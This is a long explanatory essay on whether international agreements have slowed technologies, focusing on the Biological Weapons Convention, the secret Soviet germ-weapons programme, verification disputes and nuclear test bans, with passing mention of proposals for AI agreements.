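# Have international agreements ever slowed a technology's development?

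## How an agreement could slow a technology, and how one would know

International agreements on technology are promises between states not to possess, test, sell or use something. Some are treaties, which bind the states that join them, and others are declarations without legal force. Since 1925 states have made such promises about germ weapons, nuclear explosions, refrigerant gases, battlefield lasers and human cloning. People who fear a new technology often cite these agreements as proof that governments can hold one back. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, cited nuclear diplomacy as a precedent for a pause among rival AI laboratories, according to Quartz (2026), though his company also warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

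People who disagree about this record tend to count different things. Optimists count restrictions that worked. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, lists uranium enrichment, new medicines, housing and even hairdressing as fields that governments regulate tightly. Almost all of these are national rules enforced by courts and police, unlike a promise between rival states. Sceptics count failures and obstacles. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls the demand for an agreement on AI-designed germ weapons "disconnected from reality" and recalls the stockpiles that Russia built. Advocates of a treaty can also be cautious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, treats earlier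 agreements as evidence that similar mechanisms are feasible, but not as a guarantee that they would achieve their purpose.

Neither count shows whether an agreement caused anyone to learn less, or to learn things later. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one of the few pieces to raise that question. It reviews limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research. Its first case is again a national rule, the 1954 American decision to classify cryptography as a munition.

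### Research, development and deployment

Research is work to find out whether and how something can be done. Development turns a known possibility into a working product or weapon, and includes testing. Deployment is the production, sale, fielding and use of the finished product or weapon.

A ban on deployment can leave research untouched. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to build nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles, and neither country built one while the treaty was in force. Yet by the end of fiscal year 1990 the United States had spent about $20 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence research programme that President Reagan launched in 1983. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

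Research and development are hard to separate in practice. American negotiators in 1972 treated development as beginning when a prototype left the laboratory for field tests, and they placed no limit on research because compliance would have been hard to check. This distinction doesn't work in biology. The arms-control specialist Goldblat (1997) points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that a country can develop a warfare agent inside a research facility and then quickly produce it in quantity. Research for a vaccine may also look the same as research for a weapon. Goldblat suggests that this difficulty may explain why the convention doesn't restrict research.

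### What an agreement can forbid, and how a ban reaches the laboratory

In a report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts weapons agreements by the stage at which they act (CNAS, 2022). Some keep states away from the underlying technology, some allow the technology but ban the weapon, and some only limit the number of weapons.

An agreement's effect on research depends on which step it prohibits. A ban on possession means a state may not lawfully field the technology, though it may still study it. A ban on tests comes between laboratory and factory, so designers can still do calculations but cannot see whether the device works. A ban on sale removes the customer, and it may well speed up some research because firms that lose a product look for a substitute. A ban on use, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, leaves an army free to study the weapon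 and even to build it. A ban on a medical application forbids the final step, such as the birth of a cloned child, while work on cells may continue under each country's rules.

States make these agreements, but scientists and companies do the work, so governments need ways to make them comply. They can pass laws. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to prohibit the banned activities on its own territory, although Goldblat found in 1997 that some parties had not taken the necessary steps. Governments can also control materials. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, observes that governments failed to keep the general secrets of nuclear weapons but managed to restrict raw materials, processes and key components. Governments can also withhold money, as the United States Congress did in 1996 when it barred federal funds for research that creates, destroys or harms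 human embryos.

Reputation and expected profit work less visibly. Reputation depends on norms, which are shared expectations about what is acceptable, whether or not a law backs them. Researchers mostly work openly, in organisations that want to obey the law and depend on grants and prestige, and businesses tend to avoid lawsuits and uncertain rules. Sandberg concludes that bans hinder research and commerce more than the technology itself. His best example is recreational drugs, whose production and use remained widespread through decades of prohibition while scientific study of them fell drastically. If he is right, an agreement could slow research that its text never mentions, so the text alone may not show the agreement's full effect.

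### What would count as evidence

The natural signs of a slowdown are falling numbers of patents, papers and experiments, and shrinking budgets and staff. Each of them can mislead.

Patents are a poor guide to weapons development because they mostly cover inventions that somebody hopes to sell. A 1952 law also lets the American government place secrecy orders on patents it considers a danger to national security, which keeps them out of the public count. A drop in published papers is just as ambiguous, because scientists stop publishing both when they give up a subject and when their work becomes secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals and correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

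Nuclear tests are easy to count because the explosions shake the ground. Biological experiments are much harder to count. Goldblat notes that a few people can produce large quantities of potent toxins in a short time, in facilities that are difficult to identify. Budgets can also mislead, because dual-use work, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, can continue under a peaceful heading. Staff departures don't show that a country has lost expertise, since people who change jobs keep what they know. After renouncing biological weapons in 1969, the United States turned former germ-warfare facilities into medical research centres and confined its military programmes to defence, a real change of purpose that did not erase the expertise.

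Secret programmes are the worst case because they can defeat all of these measures at once. The Soviet Union falsely declared that it possessed no weapons or agents of the kind the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits, so anyone relying on official statements would have recorded a success. Much therefore depends on verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance. The convention has no specific provisions for verification and does not even require its members to declare what they hold.

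How quickly work resumes after an agreement ends is another kind of evidence, because a state that no longer has to hide its ability may choose to show it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States formally withdrew on 2 August 2019 and launched a cruise missile from the ground on 18 August, according to the defence publication Janes. *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout* (2019), from the German broadcaster DW, reports that the missile flew more than 500 kilometres and that Pentagon officials had spoken of such a test as early as March. Sixteen days is too short a time to design a missile, and the Pentagon had used a variant of the existing Tomahawk and a launcher of a type already on navy ships. The treaty had kept such missiles off American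 land launchers for three decades without taking away the ability to build them. Slow resumption would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that skills had decayed or only that nobody was in a hurry.

### Did the agreement cause it?

Even if the evidence shows that work slowed, the agreement may not have been the cause. To find out, one needs to know what would have happened without it. The largest nuclear explosion in history took place in 1961, two years before the first treaty against nuclear tests, so whether test bans kept bombs from growing depends on whether anybody still wanted a bigger one. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges that the bans probably helped. That is a judgement about demand for larger bombs, which cannot be determined from the date of the record explosion.

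Another difficulty is that states tend to sign agreements that ask for what they would have done anyway, so compliance alone does not show that an agreement had an effect. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this selection problem with a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. A school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same small number in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the likelihood that her own district's orchestras switched to easier music.

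Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a Soviet-American arms agreement of 1979, was shallow in this sense. It allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, and its limits matched what both sides were already planning to build.

The same article gives a reason why states would prefer shallow treaties. In its model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent consider cutting them together. As the cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so deeper cuts need longer punishment. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning also applies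 to technology. A ban on a technology that promises a large advantage is a deep agreement, and high compliance with shallow agreements is a poor guide to whether states would keep it.

Measuring an agreement's depth requires estimating what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and they admit that both are crude. Both break down when circumstances change. The START agreement cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, but any forecast of Soviet arsenals assumed that the Soviet Union would survive, and it soon dissolved. When states ban a technology before it is produced, there are no production figures to project from.

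Treaties may still matter. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) prompted a statistical dispute, in which Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and still change what they do.

Displacement also makes a slowdown harder to measure, because effort barred from one technology, place or sponsor may move to another. After Congress cut off federal money for most embryonic stem-cell research, private funders continued to support it, and several American states paid for it to keep scientists from leaving. Someone counting only federal grants would have wrongly concluded that the field was collapsing.

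### Delay, redirection and abandonment

An agreement can delay a technology, so that it arrives later than it would have without the agreement. It can redirect effort towards another version or purpose, as may have happened after the 1995 laser protocol, when armies went on developing lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors. Or it can lead people to abandon the technology permanently.

While an agreement holds, one cannot tell whether a technology has been delayed or abandoned. In his "technology completion conjecture", which Sandberg discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that all important capabilities will eventually be obtained unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. If the conjecture is true, every apparent abandonment is a long delay. Sandberg thinks that delay can still be very valuable, provided that protective technologies arrive before the delayed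 one.

Even when a technology clearly hasn't been developed, it can be hard to tell whether a treaty is the reason. No army has a militarily useful way of controlling the weather, and a 1977 convention prohibits hostile modification of the environment. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), credits treaties with ending the Vietnam-era programmes. But Sandberg stresses that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable to begin with, and the American seeding flights over Indochina had stopped in 1972, so the convention probably confirmed a retreat already under way. Catalogues of technologies left unbuilt, including Maas's own and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contain many that states or companies gave up because of cost, politics or public opposition, without any treaty.

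### The agreements and what they forbid

Each year given is when states signed or adopted the text. Most of the prohibitions do not restrict laboratory research, and the two on ocean fertilisation explicitly exempt it.

| Year | Agreement | What the text forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Geneva Protocol | Use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
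| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification, and of weapons to deliver them |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nationwide defences against long-range missiles, and the development, testing and deployment of mobile, sea-, air- and space-based systems |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons |
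| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Production and consumption of listed ozone-depleting chemicals above set limits |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Possession, production and flight-testing of ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
| 1995 | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions |
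| 1997 | Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention | Interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants |
| 1998 | Oviedo Convention's protocol on cloning | Any intervention to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead |
| 2005 | UN Declaration on Human Cloning (non-binding) | Human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life |
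| 2008 | London Convention and Protocol resolution (non-binding) | Ocean fertilisation other than legitimate scientific research |
| 2013 | London Protocol amendment | Ocean fertilisation, except legitimate scientific research under a permit |

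## Banning possession without inspection: biological weapons

States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The convention was the first treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons in war, so a state that joined it could still lawfully build an arsenal of them.

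Both superpowers joined the convention. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so complying required little change. The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its programme after joining, so its case tests whether a ban can slow a country that is breaking it.

### What the text forbids

In Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification (quoted in the US State Department's 2025 compliance report). The ban also covers weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

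The same germ culture can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in an arsenal, depending on its purpose. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a review of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans calls the definition "almost a post-modern parody" because it depends on whether the possessor's lawyers can think of another excuse for having the material. He allows that some ambiguity may be unavoidable.

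The Biological Weapons Convention bans development but not research, and it has no test for when research becomes development. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that people have tried several times to draw a line between civilian and weapons work, without a satisfactory result. Nuclear weapons depend on a fuel cycle with recognisable stages, while biology has no equivalent.

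The convention has weak means of enforcement. Under Article V, members consult one another when a problem arises. Under Article VI, a member may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now. Any member may leave with three months' notice. The convention has no inspectors. Its members did not create a support unit until 2006, and that unit, based in Geneva, has a staff of about four. The organisation that enforces the later ban on chemical weapons employs around 500 people.

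### What the treaty added in the United States

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, more than two years before anyone signed the convention. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, records that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, negotiators had always handled them together with chemical weapons. Moscow opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971.

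By Leitenberg's dates, the United States had ordered an end to its programme and begun destroying its stocks before it signed the convention. This conflicts with Lynn Eden's claim, in her introduction to the roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, that signing the convention ended the programme.

The United States was also giving up weapons its armed forces did not much want, which makes this an almost pure case of the selection problem. According to Philip Egert, another of the reviewers, the book found that after almost three decades the American programme could research, produce and test biological weapons, but had not produced one that suited military doctrine or needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames weak coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority. The programme had no equivalent of General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project and kept political leaders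 informed and the project funded. Nuclear weapons were also a substitute, since they already gave Washington a way to retaliate against a germ attack.

Still, the treaty turned Nixon's policy, which a later president could have reversed alone, into a legal obligation. The Senate approved the convention unanimously on 16 December 1974, and President Ford signed the instrument of ratification the following month. The heads of all federal departments and agencies then had to certify full compliance as of 26 December 1975. The certification mattered because Senate investigators had revealed earlier that year that a CIA official had kept a small stock of toxin in defiance of Nixon's order.

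Chemical weapons offer a comparison. The United States also stopped producing them in 1969, but no treaty then banned their possession, and in December 1987 it resumed production to counter the Soviet stockpile. No president reopened the germ-weapons programme. The comparison is imperfect, because the American military valued chemical weapons more and knew that the Soviet Union had large stocks of them. But it suggests that the convention helped to make a unilateral decision last, though it did not cause that decision.

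The convention did not slow American research on dangerous diseases. Alex Spelling, a historian on the same panel, notes that the United States has since spent tens of billions of dollars on defences against biological attack. Most of that money came after September 2001, and all of it is lawful if the purpose is protection.

The limits of "protection" became a public dispute the same month, when *The New York Times* reported on three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet-designed bomb, with no live agent in it. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercially available parts, to learn whether anyone would notice, and ran it on harmless organisms. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against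 it.

American officials said all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that Article I makes an exception for protective purposes in its clause on germs and toxins, but not in its clause on weapons. Officials answered that a bomb built to study a threat is not "designed" for hostile use. Both readings are possible. Critics also complained that Washington had left the projects out of the annual declarations on biological defence that members exchange. American officials would very likely have worried about the same work in Iran. In its 2025 report, the State Department raised concerns about Iran's dual-use research and incomplete declarations, but conceded that it is difficult to tell which of that research is permitted and which is prohibited.

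### The Soviet programme after signature

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates a second, much larger effort from about 1972. Its aim was to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs more useful as weapons. Soviet leaders decided to start it between 1969 and 1971, while Nixon was closing the American programme and diplomats were drafting the ban.

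Zilinskas explains the decision partly by rivalry with the West and partly by the way the Soviet state acquired weapons. He also gives a reason that had little to do with strategy. Soviet biology was backward after decades of political interference, and biologists who wanted to catch up decided to "play the military card" to win support for genetic engineering. Carus (2014) makes the same point in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the main history of the subject, by Milton Leitenberg, Raymond Zilinskas and Jens Kuhn. If they are right, the convention did not provoke the expansion and was unlikely to prevent it.

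Suspicion also played a part. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes a deception campaign in which the United States falsely implied in the late 1960s that it had a clandestine germ programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". It may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. In Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they suggest that the campaign may also have led to a massive expansion of one Soviet weapon. The treaty could not correct this belief because, without inspection, a government that really had stopped had no convincing way to prove it.

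The programme had five military facilities and a complex of nearly 50 institutes and production plants, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The plants worked under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director before he defected in 1992, put the programme's peak workforce at about 60,000, roughly half of it in Biopreparat. No outsider has been able to check that figure against Russian records.

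*Bioweapons from Russia* says the violation lasted nearly two decades, while NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* says more than fifteen years. The difference is mostly due to whether one counts from the treaty's signature in 1972 or its entry into force in 1975.

The programme's achievements are far more disputed. Alibek wrote that the Soviet military had long-range missiles ready to carry germ warheads. Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend that no such warhead entered service, and that work on a cruise missile to carry germs began only in the last years of the Cold War. They could describe only two weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer. Carus accepts much of this but finds it hard to believe that such a massive programme had such limited military results. Eden, by contrast, credits the programme with hundreds of tons of agent, a figure she takes from a 1998 newspaper report of a defector's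 warnings.

The dispute persists because the witnesses saw only part of the programme. Russia keeps all the documents from the period classified, and the officers who ran the military side have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. The testimony comes from Biopreparat's scientists and managers, who were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. In an earlier article, Zilinskas described the military side, which they could not see, as the larger and more important part. Carus adds that almost nothing is known about the laboratories that served the intelligence services, and that the historians found code names for programmes but could learn nothing else about them. Low estimates of Soviet success therefore rest partly on missing evidence.

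Other governments learned of the scale of the programme by luck. In 1979 an accidental release from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but had no right under the convention to inspect the site. The first senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989. In 1991 a joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, drawing on a 1998 *New Yorker* article by Richard Preston, recounts that the team found cleaned-up laboratories and met flat denials. One British inspector told Preston that the programme was clearly "the most successful biological weapons program on earth".

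President Boris Yeltsin confirmed on 11 April 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered it to stop. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits, but these never included the military institutes and soon petered out. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials went back to calling the Soviet work purely defensive.

### Did secrecy slow the programmes that broke the ban?

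Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made the best argument that the convention impeded development even where states broke it. The argument starts from the kind of knowledge that development requires. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley looked at past programmes and found that having the right information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon. Much of what scientists know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully write it down. Some of it passes only between people who work side by side, and some only through years of collaboration, so it stays with particular people in particular places.

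Her book gives other examples, some from outside germ-weapons work. One much-discussed influenza experiment took ten years to prepare and four years to carry out, but the published article was only eight pages long. In the early 2000s the American government struggled to reproduce a foam used in Trident missile warheads, because the people who knew how to make it had retired or moved on. Both superpowers lost time and money whenever they moved germ-weapons work from one site to another.

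When a treaty makes a programme illegal, its managers must hide it. They choose staff for loyalty before skill, divide the work so that nobody knows too much, and discourage the travel and conversation through which hands-on knowledge spreads. They scatter sites to avoid detection. Outsiders can't check the results, so errors go uncorrected. This secrecy raises costs and slows progress, even without inspections. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes in the roundtable that the convention had the effect of "driving underground" every programme that continued or began after its signature, and that this effect, which analysts usually count as a defect, was a benefit.

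Her main evidence is the Soviet record. During its last twenty years, when it was illegal, the programme received enormous sums, staff and buildings. The expansion was meant to produce a weapon based on a genetically engineered germ, but it did not. Facilities were far apart and competed with each other, staff falsified results, and methods that worked at one institute did not spread to the others.

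But several facts in her own account and in Zilinskas's weaken the link to the treaty. She notes that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite a twenty-year head start, so it was already performing badly when possession was still lawful. The 1928 decree that founded the programme was secret, and when Marshal Voroshilov boasted in 1938 that the country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an aggressor, the Kremlin regarded the remark as a gross indiscretion. Moscow therefore had reasons to hide the programme long before the treaty gave it another.

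Most of the faults she lists were faults of the Soviet system. Stalin and his favoured biologist Trofim Lysenko removed many competent scientists. The secret police, the Communist Party and the official trade unions had representatives in every facility, and the planned economy caused widespread shortages. A legal programme would have had the same problems. The American programme, which was legal, also disappointed its military customers, which suggests that living organisms are difficult material for weapons.

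Hymans also asks her how the programme accomplished anything if it was organised so badly. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this because, in her view, Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and the successes came from a few directors and politicians who managed to work around the system. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist on the panel, thinks the Soviet complex had so many problems that it is a poor test of whether genetic engineering can produce new germ weapons at all. By the same reasoning, it is a poor test of the effects of secrecy alone.

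If secrecy halved what each Soviet scientist achieved (an invented figure, and probably too high) but the workforce tripled over the same period, total output would still have risen by half. The convention may well have reduced what the Soviet programme achieved per rouble, but the leadership greatly increased its spending.

The disagreement over results also depends on what counts as a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts one only when a state has an agent and a way to deliver it that could cause mass casualties. Hymans objects that a programme which could have killed tens of thousands in Sverdlovsk, had the wind blown the other way, was dangerous whether or not it had a proper battlefield weapon. She replies that the leak was an accident involving an agent still under development. But by her definition the Soviet Union did become a biological weapons power, because it designed and tested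 several kinds of bomb. She therefore argues only that secrecy caused delay and waste.

Iraq's programme ran from about 1985 to 1991 on far fewer resources, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that it never produced a working weapon. She attributes the failure to violent political interference, a lack of expertise, repeated interruptions, secrecy and poor organisation. Her judgement is about how well the weapons would have worked, since Iraq told UN inspectors in 1995 that it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 war.

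It is unclear how much of this was due to the convention. Iraq signed it in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the UN Security Council required it to after the Gulf War, so it was not a full party at any point during the programme. As a signatory it was still obliged not to undermine the treaty, and it certainly hid the work, but it had other reasons for hiding it, including fear of Israeli and American attack. Hymans points out that Iraq began with a reasonably good scientific base and then weeded out professional scientists, which no treaty required, because Saddam Hussein's government wanted party loyalists.

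Two smaller cases support the same conclusion. South Africa, a party to the convention, ran a secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s. Its director, Wouter Basson, was completely free of political and military control and used that freedom for personal gain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites the programme to show that autonomy alone doesn't produce good science, though Hymans notes that it did succeed in its main task of supplying death squads with assassination weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed completely. It was hiding from the police, and it lost hands-on knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Its failure closely resembles the others, although arms control between states played no part in it.

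The argument soundly explains how secrecy hurts a weapons programme, but it is weaker on what the convention contributed. The ban plausibly reduced the Soviet programme's contact with foreign scientists and made it somewhat less efficient. We can't tell how much from these cases, because each combined secrecy with dictatorship, crime or incompetence.

The argument may also be weakening over time. Eden asked in 2016 whether it would still hold for CRISPR, which makes gene editing much easier, and concluded that the book supplied the right questions. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a sympathetic reader's summary, disputes the book's optimism that advances in biotechnology won't drastically erode the barriers.

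Montgomery asks why, if germ weapons are so difficult to develop, hostile governments shouldn't be left to waste their money on them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this would require certainty that the programmes will fail, and American intelligence has a weak record of assessing them. Because work that is impossible in one setting may be possible in another, she would prefer to keep disrupting such programmes.

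### The verification protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the convention tried to add inspection. After the Iraqi and Soviet programmes came to light, they set up a group of experts in 1991 to examine possible methods, and in 1994 they created an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and created a new organisation to investigate suspected violations.

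On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who could hide a small illegal effort inside a legitimate laboratory, and that visits would expose American defence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The newspaper reports about the CIA's bomb and the plant in Nevada appeared six weeks later, and many critics linked them to the rejection. At the review conference that December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year without agreement. The Obama administration declined to revive the protocol in 2009.

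Egert reports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that inspection is no panacea but could delay or disrupt a programme, especially early on, while its scientists are still accumulating knowledge. On this view, an inspector who finds nothing may still have done some good, because the people hiding the programme had to move equipment, suspend experiments and break up teams.

Iraq in the 1990s came closest to testing both positions. UN inspectors had rights there that no voluntary protocol would have granted, and Iraq still concealed the offensive nature of its programme from them for four years, which supports the American objection. But the inspectors oversaw the demolition of Iraq's main production plant in 1996, and the American-led survey after the 2003 invasion found no evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme after the demolition. Inspection seems to have helped keep the work from resuming,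 along with sanctions and the threat of air strikes.

### Compliance findings and the Geneva talks in 2026

In place of inspection, members exchange annual declarations, which are politically but not legally binding, and individual governments publish their own conclusions about one another. The fullest of these are in the State Department's annual report. In the April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, the United States assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and violates both Article I and Article II, under which members must destroy their weapons or turn them to peaceful use. In the department's view, Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. Its public evidence includes the continuing renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once specialised in turning viruses into weapons, and a series of annual declarations in which Russia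 reported "nothing new to declare". The two governments did not discuss the matter in 2024, and Washington instead imposed sanctions on several Russian institutes, companies and individuals.

Independent scholars have been more careful. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the situation in Russia "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", as the Federation of American Scientists reports, and said only that Russia may maintain parts of an offensive programme. Zilinskas thought in 2016 that remnants of the Soviet effort might become the basis of a third programme. The State Department presumably has intelligence that scholars lack, but American agencies wrongly believed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had an active germ-weapons programme.

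According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the same report finds that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. North Korea joined the convention in 1987. If the finding is correct, almost four decades of membership have not ended the programme.

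Russia, in turn, accuses Ukraine of violating the convention. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Russian Defence Ministry made this accusation in June 2026, citing American documents about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The ministry pointed to a map of sites where scientists had studied dangerous diseases. Public health laboratories everywhere lawfully study such diseases, so the map doesn't establish a violation. In 2022 Russia had become the first member of the convention to lodge a formal complaint under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted in the Security Council for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

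At the end of 2022 the convention's members set up a working group in Geneva to strengthen it, with compliance and verification on the agenda for the first time in two decades. The group has until the tenth review conference to finish its work. *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), a UN brochure, lists that conference for 2027. Decisions need consensus, so any member government can block them. The American position has shifted somewhat, at least in public. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system.

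Some of the proposals are modest. Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, describes meetings that the UN's disarmament research institute held on how science could support the treaty, from expert advice to practical tools. Switzerland had suggested a committee to review new technologies in August 2015. Other proposals are broader. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as risks that AI makes worse. When the working group met again in December 2026, 51 years after the convention came into force, members were still discussing how to check compliance. Secretary-General António Guterres urged the group by video to tighten controls, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN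 Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026).

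## Banning tests: nuclear explosions, missiles and ocean fertilisation

The Soviet germ-weapons institutes hid their scale for almost two decades because biologists can do most of that work in closed laboratories. Some other technologies require tests that other countries can detect. A physicist can calculate how a new warhead should explode, and an engineer can run a missile's engine on a stand, but neither will be very confident that the weapon works until someone sets off the warhead or flies the missile. Seismometers record the explosion, and radars and satellites track the flight, so rival governments can check a promise to stop testing without entering a laboratory.

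A promise not to test slows development only if designers need the test. If they can learn the same thing from a computer simulation, or from a similar test that the agreement allows, the work will continue.

### Nuclear tests move underground

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first informally paused nuclear testing from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). During the pause, American scientists carried out 46 "hydronuclear" experiments to learn whether an accident could set off a nuclear blast in a warhead. They put a reduced amount of fissile material inside the warhead's ordinary explosives and kept the fission energy below that of a pound of TNT. President Eisenhower ruled that such experiments did not count as weapon tests. The National Research Council's technical review, *The Comprehensive Nuclear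 Test Ban Treaty* (2012), describes them in detail.

The Soviet Union ended the pause on 1 September 1961 and carried out 59 tests by the end of the year. It could not have prepared that many tests in four months, so it must have continued preparing during the pause.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 allowed underground nuclear tests because the parties could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow offered three. The treaty banned tests everywhere else, where each side could detect explosions from a distance.

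*The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests that followed. It is compiled by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports a complete ban.

| Country | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests since |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| All others | 32 | 279 |
| World | 600 | 1,456 |

Testing moved underground and became more frequent, from an average of about 32 tests a year worldwide between 1945 and 1963 to about 44 a year between 1964 and 1996. It might have grown faster without the treaty, since the three powers and France had set off 178 devices in 1962 alone, but the treaty didn't stop weapons designers from carrying out the tests they wanted. It did end American, British and Soviet testing in the air, and with it most of the radioactive fallout. France and China, which had not signed, continued to test in the atmosphere until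 1974 and 1980 respectively.

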